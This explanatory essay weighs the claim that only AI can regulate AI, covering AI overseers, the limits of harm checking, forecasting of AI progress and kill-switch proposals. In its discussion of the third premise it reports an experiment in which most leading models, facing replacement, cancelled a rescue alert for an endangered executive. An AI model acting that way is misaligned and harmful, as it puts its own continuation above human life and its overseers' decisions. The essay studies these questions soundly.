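# Can AI Regulate AI? The Argument That Humans Cannot Anticipate How AI Will Develop

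## The claim that only AI can regulate AI

AI regulation is governments' effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the companies that build them, follow public rules. So far, people do most of this work. Legislators write the rules, officials check whether companies follow them, and courts or agencies impose penalties. Some technologists and scholars argue that AI develops too fast and too unpredictably for human regulators, so AI systems will have to oversee other AI systems. An AI overseer is a system that does this job, and the overseen system is the one it checks.

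The best-known wording, "Only AI can regulate AI," comes from Thomas Friedman's 2025 New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. Friedman credits the principle to Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, and gives speed, scale and unpredictability as his reasons. Developers release better systems every few months. Private companies worldwide build them, whereas a few governments controlled nuclear weapons, and Friedman expects the systems to be built into watches, cars and pacemakers. They also do things their developers did not plan. Mundie recalls that companies trained early models on internet text, most of it English, and then found that the models could translate between languages, although nobody had programmed them to. Friedman compares human institutions in charge of an autonomous drone fleet to a dog in charge of the New York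 Stock Exchange.

The complaint about speed and scale is that there is more to check than people can check, while the complaint about unpredictability is that people cannot foresee how AI will develop. The first problem can occur without the second. For example, a customs office can receive more parcels than it can inspect even if none of them contains anything unexpected.

Mundie had held this view for some years. In an interview for Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he described policy work with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that began about six years earlier. He said that he and a couple of others could see no way to govern AI in the long run "unless you used an AI to do it", and he did not think that examining models or writing guidelines would be enough. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, expressed the same view on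 ABC News in December 2024. The Hill's *Former Google CEO* quotes him as saying, "Humans will not be able to police AI," though he thought AI systems should be able to. Schmidt and Mundie had just published *Genesis* with the late Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state. According to the Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026), Mundie and Friedman's framework is now part of a Stanford initiative that studies trust in AI.

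### Models, training and agents

Most of the systems at issue are large language models or products that run on them. A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow the text it is given. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, which developers set by training rather than choosing them one by one. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it. This repeats an enormous number of times. In later rounds developers reward the kinds of answer they want, to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Developers know how they built the model, but they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do with a new input, so they have to test it. Mundie told the podcaster Lynn Thoman, in *AI Will Transform the World*, that people still control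 the algorithms and the training material, "at least for the time being".

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to other software, that pursues a goal through many steps with little human intervention. The model proposes a step (a search, a payment, a change to a file), the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to propose the next step. Schmidt, on Amanpour and Company's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), gives the example of building a house, where agents could find the architect, deal with the land-use questions and make the purchase. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent takes actions that an overseer has to check, and some of them can't be undone. The overseer is often a language model too. It receives the other system's output or planned action and a question, such as whether it breaks a given rule, and returns a verdict.

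The argument from speed has grown stronger since Friedman's column. Kelsey Piper (2026) reports in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of the work of developing new models to AI, and that human oversight will shrink as they do. Karen Kornbluh (2026) cites a finding in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the work.

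### The Etzionis' AI Guardians

The fullest early statement of the idea came nine years before the slogan, in two 2016 articles, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* and *Keeping AI Legal*. In them, Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which drive cars or grant loans, and oversight programs, which they called AI Guardians.

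The Etzionis gave three reasons why people could not guard AI systems unaided. The first was that the systems keep learning after launch. A self-driving car may obey the speed limit when it leaves the factory, then observe other cars exceeding it and begin to do the same, so a certificate issued before the sale proves little. The second was opacity. In their example, a bank loses a discrimination case over its loan software, although it had told the programmers not to use race or any stand-in for it, such as postal codes. The programmers may have disobeyed, or the program may have found by itself that race was a handy substitute for class, education and geography. An expert witness, the Etzionis said, would have to tell the court that no human can read the program and find out which. The third reason was autonomy, meaning that such systems make their own choices, as when an emergency brake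 stops a car that the driver would have kept moving.

Some of these reasons hold up better than others. The one about learning fits today's language models less well than it fitted the cars the Etzionis had in mind. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after its release, and changes come in the next version, which somebody can test first. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next is a partial exception. Autonomy, however, now extends well beyond emergency brakes. The Etzionis use the scholar Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: secrecy, the public's lack of technical knowledge, and the scale of the system. A disclosure law would deal with secrecy, and a regulator can hire people with technical knowledge. Only opacity of scale, where even the programmers can't follow the system, is much of an argument for an AI overseer.

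The Etzionis described five kinds of guardian:

| Guardian | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why a system caused harm and whether anybody intended it | A series of crashes by one manufacturer's drones |
| Auditor | Reviews the decisions a system has made | Hospital software that recommends treatment in intensive care |
| Monitor | Runs alongside a system and keeps it within the law | A program that rides along in a self-driving car |
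| Enforcer | Presses people or companies to comply | A warning to a military contractor that hackers keep breaching, then notice to its clients or loss of its clearance |
| Ethics bot | Infers a person's moral preferences from past behaviour and steers that person's devices by them | A financial program that invests only in socially responsible companies |

The ethics bot is the odd one out, since it serves its user's conscience and leaves the law to the others.

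The Etzionis argue that a guardian need not be smarter than the system it guards, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit or disable it. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison fits only some jobs. A breaker works because every dangerous overload shows up in one quantity, the current, and there is no such quantity for a biased loan or a concealed fraud. The Etzionis seem to have recognized this, because they also write in *Keeping AI Legal* that guardians will have to grow smarter as operational programs improve.

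They write that humans should have the "ultimate say" over both operational and oversight programs, and that both should have an off switch. They admit they have no new answer to the old question of who guards the guardians.

### What a regulator does

Regulation involves at least four jobs: setting rules, gathering information about what people and companies are doing, judging whether they comply, and enforcing the rules against those who don't. Several bodies often share this work. With a speed limit, a legislature or road authority sets the number, a camera measures cars' speeds, an official or a court decides whether a driver broke the limit, and a fine follows if so. The Etzionis stress that much regulation happens before anyone has done wrong, citing routine business audits, speed cameras and customs officers as examples of such preventive law.

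A speed camera does one of the jobs in traffic regulation better than a constable with a stopwatch, but nobody concludes that only cameras can regulate traffic. Most of the Etzionis' guardians are like more elaborate cameras: the interrogator and the auditor gather information and help somebody judge it, the monitor gathers and judges, and the enforcer enforces. None of them writes the public rules, which the Etzionis leave to legislatures and courts. The claim that only AI can regulate AI is fairly plausible if it is about watching millions of agent actions a day. Friedman's three reasons do not show that only AI can decide what those agents may do, which needs a separate argument.

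### Three proposals under one slogan

An AI overseer's power would depend on who decides individual cases and who can change the rules or reverse a decision. The slogan "only AI can regulate AI" doesn't specify either, so people who agree with it can have quite different arrangements in mind.

Human regulators can use AI as a tool. The system reads files, runs tests or flags odd behaviour, and an official decides. Most of the Etzionis' guardians are tools of this kind. Their complaint in *Keeping AI Legal* is about "unassisted" auditors, inspectors and police, and their remedy is to give these officials AI assistance. In the loan case, the interrogator would report to the court, which would still give judgment.

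AI can also be an automatic overseer under human authority. It decides each case without waiting for a person, but people have written its rules and can rewrite them or switch it off. The Etzionis' monitor and enforcer programs are overseers of this kind, and the Etzionis would give them considerable power. If a passenger overrides a car's software and then drives dangerously, the program could overrule the passenger, steer to the roadside and stop, though the passenger would still be free not to use the car.

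Mundie's design belongs here too, although the slogan sounds more radical. He wants every AI product to contain a "trust adjudicator" that permits or refuses each action under the host country's rules. In remarks transcribed in Joly MacFie's *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, Mundie says that each country would enter its own rules and need not negotiate them with anybody. He similarly told Thoman that society has to set the requirements, because developers left to themselves will not produce the outcome people want. The plan fits less neatly where no written law applies, because the adjudicator would fall back on widely shared moral beliefs, and the machine would then be deciding what those beliefs require. Schmidt's "police" would also act on human instructions. He told Amanpour and Company that AI systems "are under our control", that people decide how to train them,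 and that there will be kill switches.

Finally, AI can itself be the authority, meaning that its decisions stand even when people disagree, or that it chooses the aims as well as the means. None of these authors asks for this outright. *Genesis* comes nearest, in passages that Ralph Losey quotes at length in his review, *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025). Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie write that some risks, in diplomacy and defence and perhaps elsewhere, can be managed "only by AI itself", and that non-human intelligence could "manage its own emergence", at least in security and geopolitics. They expect people to accept a machine's impartiality as a divorcing couple accepts a mediator's. But a mediator can only propose terms, not impose them, so the comparison supports much less than the surrounding passage claims. Elsewhere in the book they insist that humans keep the power of conscious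 choice, yet The Washington Times (2024) quotes them as saying that humanity cannot count on "tactical human control" over the long run. It is hard to say what they would do if an AI and a government disagreed.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the argument out in steps. Put together from what they write, it runs roughly like this:

1. Humans cannot anticipate how AI will develop.
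2. Regulation requires such anticipation.
3. AI overseers can do what human regulators cannot.
4. So AI must regulate AI.

Premise 1, the foresight premise, could be false even if the others are true. Officials could then write adequate rules ahead of time, and AI overseers would be convenient but not necessary. Schmidt offers some evidence for the premise. He told Amanpour and Company that "None of us foresaw" the harm that social media did to young people and to politics. But he added that they might have foreseen it with some non-technical people in the room. That would make it a failure of foresight among engineers rather than a limit on humans in general.

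Premise 2 could be false even if nobody can foresee anything about AI. In the same interview, Schmidt accepts that AI companies will make mistakes and do some initial harm, but says what matters is that it does not happen again. He recalls that at Google, a fault that appeared in the morning had to be fixed by noon. The Etzionis observe that free societies deter most misuse of tools by punishing it afterwards, and would apply the same principle to autonomous machines. Neither approach requires predicting how AI will develop. Friedman would presumably reply with his comparison of advanced AI to a nuclear bazooka in everyone's hands, since some harms leave no time to fix them. Piper wants to regulate the people who are spending billions to build these systems, and a company's conduct may be much easier to anticipate than its model's.

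If only premise 3 is false, nobody can regulate AI. Mundie defended the premise to Thoman by arguing that reconciling the rules of many societies is the sort of complex problem at which AI excels and humans do not. The Etzionis add that an AI guardian costs a fraction of what human review would and has no motives or interests of its own. An experiment cited in Friedman's column casts doubt on the claim about motives. Researchers told leading models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the executive lay unconscious in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels. More than half of the models cancelled the rescue alert. Friedman uses the experiment to show why AI needs a referee, but the referee would also be an AI.

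The word "must" in the conclusion also rules out doing without the technology. *Genesis* states a preference for a world with no artificial general intelligence (a system with all the abilities of a human mind, or more) over a world with one that does not share human aims. When Marketplace asked Mundie why that was not a reason to shut the work down, he said a shutdown is a lost cause unless it binds every actor on the planet. Kornbluh instead wants a faster form of democratic control if institutions are too slow.

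Even if every premise is partly true, the argument has another problem. Premises 1 and 2 are about foresight, but AI overseers mostly offer speed, patience and low cost. Mundie's adjudicator would judge each action as it comes up and would forecast nothing. Either regulation requires foresight, which the adjudicator does not provide, or the adjudicator is enough and premise 2 is wrong. The argument is stronger without the appeal to foresight. Some rules are worth little unless somebody checks every action, and people cannot check every action of millions of fast agents, but AI overseers perhaps can. This supports giving AI overseers the job of checking, but it doesn't change who should write the rules.

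## How far humans can anticipate AI's development

Someone who says that humans cannot anticipate AI's development may mean that nobody can predict exactly what a system will output, how capable the next system will be, when a particular ability will arrive, or what AI will do to society. These predictions are not equally hard, so the foresight premise could be true of some and false of others. An engineer may have no idea how a new chatbot will answer a strange question, yet know within a few points how it will score on an exam, and be very bad at predicting its effect on the market for private tutors.

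### Exact outputs

The most general argument against prediction comes from the theory of computation. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program can tell, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. The argument starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s. The problem is whether a checker could read any program with its input and report whether the program will finish or run for ever. No such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops for ever if the checker reports that it will finish and finishes if the checker reports that it will loop, so the checker would be wrong either way.

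The proof about harm goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker. For any program and input, it reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anybody, and then carries out some harmful act.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and only then. If T runs for ever, the new program never reaches the harmful act.
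4. So the harm checker's report on the new program reveals whether T finishes. This works for every T, which means that the harm checker solves the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, there is no perfect harm checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than the best human minds, could run any program. A system that reliably contained it would need the checker that cannot exist.

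An AI overseer is a program, so the proof applies to it. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point themselves when they describe mathematical limits to "our ability to use one AI to guarantee" that another poses no catastrophic risk. It is less clear that the proof applies to people, since it covers human judgement only if a computer could in principle reproduce that judgement. Undecidability is therefore a poor reason to replace human regulators with AI, because it limits AI regulators at least as much as human ones.

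The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker could still be right about many programs and report when it cannot tell. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the harmful programs and letting all the harmless ones run. Without the second requirement, a crude overseer could block every program it can't clear. The proof allows this, but the overseer would also block a lot of harmless software, which would be expensive.

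Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver, the program of a given tiny size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but particular cases can be solved. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record holder among machines with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had managed to analyze about 40 other machines. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case and confirmed the record. Engineers can similarly prove that some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, behave as intended, though Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that these methods could cope with a superintelligence.

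Today's language models are in one respect easier to predict than Turing's programs, because they always stop. A model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each piece of text, and developers cap the length of its answer. Anyone who has a copy of the model and controls its random choices can run it on a given input to find out exactly what it outputs. But nobody can run it on every input that people will send, or test an agent in advance on every situation it will meet once it acts in the world.

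### Why a chess program's victory is predictable

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes a different argument, which needs no theory of computation. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any human, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which is a contradiction. The argument works reasonably well for someone who predicts by thought alone, but it fails for someone who runs a copy of the system and reads off the result, which takes a computer and no special intelligence. Yampolskiy also claims only that nobody can predict the system's specific actions precisely and consistently, and he accepts that statistical predictions can still beat chance. An AI overseer less capable than the system it oversees would be in the same position as the human.

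Chess shows how much remains predictable. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make next. If they had, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know, as Yampolskiy points out, that it would try to win. A strong program discards the moves that lose, and many different sequences of the remaining moves end in victory. Which sequence appears on the board depends on small details of the program's search and on the opponent's replies, whereas the result depends mostly on the difference in strength, and past games measure that. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent can expect to score

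1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. There is no chess in the formula at all.

Physics has many similar cases. For example, people can predict how a gas will behave without tracking individual atoms. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computational systems whose large-scale behaviour is predictable, even though nobody can work out the details without running every step. So a regulator can reasonably hope to know what a system can bring about without knowing each step.

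The comparison with chess is less useful when the steps toward a goal can do harm. A chess program has one agreed goal and a fixed set of legal moves, and it can't damage anything on the way to winning. An agent told to make a company profitable has far more routes to its goal, and Yampolskiy observes that most routes to a desirable end are unsafe or have bad side effects. A regulator could therefore predict that the agent will succeed without knowing whether it will commit fraud.

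### Levels of ability

Developers can predict a language model's loss fairly well before they train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters, a pattern now called a scaling law. In their fit, ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11%, whether the developer started with a small model or a large one. OpenAI later used such curves to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

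A regulator, however, wants to know whether a model can write malware, and the loss only loosely indicates that. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected cases in which small models failed at a task almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over a wide range of sizes and then improved abruptly. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

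In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*⁵. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The model has improved steadily at individual digits, but its score leaps on a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, arithmetic scores rose gradually instead.

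This was good news for forecasters, though perhaps not as good as the word "mirage" suggests, because someone who needs the sum needs all five digits to be right. If a cyberattack takes twenty steps and fails when any of them fails, the ability to carry it out does arrive quite suddenly, and the smooth curve for single steps helps only a forecaster who has identified and measured those steps beforehand. In Mundie's story, early models turned out to be able to translate, and nobody could have extrapolated that ability without first thinking to test for it.

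### Dates

Forecasts with dates attached leave a record that one can score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests). Events have since settled 38 of its 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI then achieved:

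| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to grow much faster. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, although the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to forecasters' views about catastrophe by 2100, so the scores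 do not identify the experts whose long-range warnings deserve most trust.

Predictions over a single year have been more accurate. As a group, people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Experts disagree widely about the longer term. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half the variation in their panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of those forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

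#### METR's trend

Forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon more often than any other. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For example, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

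The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares METR's original figure of seven months with about three and a half months for recent models. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

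A change of this size soon makes a forecast badly wrong. As an illustration, a hypothetical model can do one-hour tasks today. If its successors' horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows in two years by a factor of 2^(24/7), or about 11, to a day and a half of work. If it doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/3.5), or about 116, to nearly three weeks of work. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so the error gets worse the further ahead one looks. Errors about dates are less severe. A hundredfold increase takes about 47 months at the slower pace and 23 at the faster, so a forecaster who assumed the slower pace when the faster one held would be two years late.

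In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile range: 15 to 40 hours). Weeks later METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, up from a previous best of about five. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by 5 March she thought more than 100 hours was likely by December. In November, according to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

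The measurements are also less precise than the smooth curve suggests. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set contained few tasks long enough to test it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The rate of growth is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

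For a forecaster, the reason the rate of AI progress changed matters more than the exact rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Extrapolation works as long as the causes of a trend stay the same, but here they changed because developers had found a new way to train models.

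#### The faster pace at Anthropic

AI's own contribution to AI research may now be another cause. The METR finding that Kornbluh cites, of a doubled pace at Anthropic, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster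 growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, it surprised people whose job is to anticipate such developments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Assessments of what AI could already do differed too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, when the company judged that they had not.

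Feedback of this kind makes forecasting harder because the pace of progress then depends on the capabilities being forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates how much faster research labour must become to double that pace. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and experiments, which she treats as equally important, so progress rises with the square root of labour. The effective speed of labour must therefore increase roughly four to nine times. She settles on about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Each number is uncertain, and small changes in the assumptions would greatly change where the process leads.

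Evidence also suggests that the trends overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's own update supports this for work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People can estimate the length of checkable tasks that the best models will manage in a year to within a factor of a few, but how much of a real job those models will be able to do is much more of a guess.

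### Effects in society

Effects are the hardest of the four to predict because they depend on what people do with a system as well as on its abilities. The 2025 forecasts are a small example. The AI Futures Project found that forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI.

Forecasts of AI's effects can also prompt people to prevent what was predicted. If an agency predicts widespread fraud by AI agents, and banks respond by limiting the payments agents can make, the fraud may never happen. The forecast will then look like a failure, even though it helped bring about what the agency wanted.

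Even an accurate forecast may not show how much AI contributed to the outcome. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the share of new staff at leading technology companies who have a year's experience or less. The median expert expects the share to stay near its current low, and some experts cite AI as a reason. If the share does stay low, that alone won't show whether the cause was AI or a shortage of money at the companies. A legislator deciding whether to tax automation would need to know the cause.

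### Whether AI foresees better

AI systems have recently become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares their predictions of real events with those of superforecasters. In July 2026, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' scores, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, runs several models and has another model combine their reasoning into a probability. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

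Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend in scores and projected that AI systems would match superforecasters on automatically generated data questions in June 2026 and on platform questions in August. They did so in May and July, respectively. So people can sometimes predict when AI will gain an ability to within a month or so, at least when a single well-maintained score measures it and the trend holds.

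In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the newest results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

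Matching the best human forecasters is an impressive result, but it does not give AI the foresight that humans supposedly lack. Those forecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

There are also doubts about the parity. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the supposedly harder questions, such as whether a given July will be the warmest on record, can be answered from databases, while decision-makers ask about new situations with little data. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but its examples are real. *The copier line* notes that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that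 price and none demonstrably beat it, so a system could do well largely by staying close to the crowd's estimate. A regulator considering a new rule seldom has a market price to start from.

These doubts bear on a proposal to use AI forecasts in regulation itself. *Artificial Regulation* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says regulators face a "knowledge problem": they cannot know for sure whether a regulation will work, so they rely on rules of thumb and regulate some things too much and others too little. The paper suggests that AI might predict more reliably which regulations will work and identify useful changes to existing ones.

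The proposal depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what difference a rule would make rather than only whether something will happen. For example, a regulator might want to know how many accidents yearly inspections of self-driving cars would prevent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the skills that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate. These forecasts are hard to test because a country either adopts a rule or doesn't, so no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Trials that introduce a rule in only some places could provide some of the missing evidence. If AI forecasters pass such tests, human officials can consult them before writing a rule, as they now consult economists.

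## Whether regulation has to anticipate what it regulates

The difficulty of predicting AI's effects matters for the argument only if regulation depends on predicting the effects of what it regulates, and plenty of regulation doesn't. A fire code requires a building to have two exits even though nobody knows where the next fire will start. AI could still be an exception, because its regulators face several difficulties at once.

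### Why AI is hard to regulate

When a technology changes faster than its rules, legal scholars call the resulting gap the pacing problem. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, blame it on politics and bureaucracy, which move more slowly than industry's laboratories. Their own paper is an example. They posted a first version in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2, and had several more generations of models to take into account by the time the journal version appeared. Congress has been slow too, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Politicians also disagreed about whether to have rules, which a faster overseer would not settle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same week that members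 had not reached a consensus and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

Governments are also short of experts, partly because AI companies want to hire the same people. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a draft bill from June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

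Even a well-staffed agency knows less about a model than its developer does. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are one example of this gap. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) favours placing independent monitors inside AI companies. An AI overseer would need the same access, and only a law or the developer's consent can provide it.

Responsibility is also spread along a supply chain. One company trains a model, a second builds an agent on it, and a third deploys the agent. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe that the first company usually has the most technical knowledge, while the others know more about how people will use the product. The model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody connects the model to particular tools.

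The last difficulty is national borders. People can use a model outside the country where its developer trained it, and Hadfield and Clark note that governments struggle to agree on anything beyond very abstract principles. Mundie's trust adjudicator would let each country enter its own rules, so governments wouldn't need to agree. It would also ease the shortage of staff, since a program can check actions all day. It would do little about access to private information or about who pays when an agent built by three companies causes harm.

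### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Later they can see the harm, but by then jobs, investments and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre in 1905, when it had few cars and little reason to object to them. By the time it had smog and traffic jams, many people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

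The pacing problem is about speed, whereas Collingridge's dilemma is about what regulators know and how hard it is for them to act. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would escape the pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it still wouldn't know what to put in the law. This early stage is especially hard with general-purpose AI because, as Hadfield and Clark point out, the engineers behind a large language model cannot anticipate and test every use of it.

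Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping technologies controllable even after they spread, rather than trying to forecast better. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two US representatives introduced in July 2026, takes a similar approach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu: *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Lawmakers can require an off switch without predicting what will go wrong, but someone still has to notice the fault in time and be willing to use the switch. If a hospital schedules every operation with an AI system, switching it off may do more harm than the fault. This is the late stage Collingridge described, when a technology is hard to control because people already depend on it.

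### The EU AI Act

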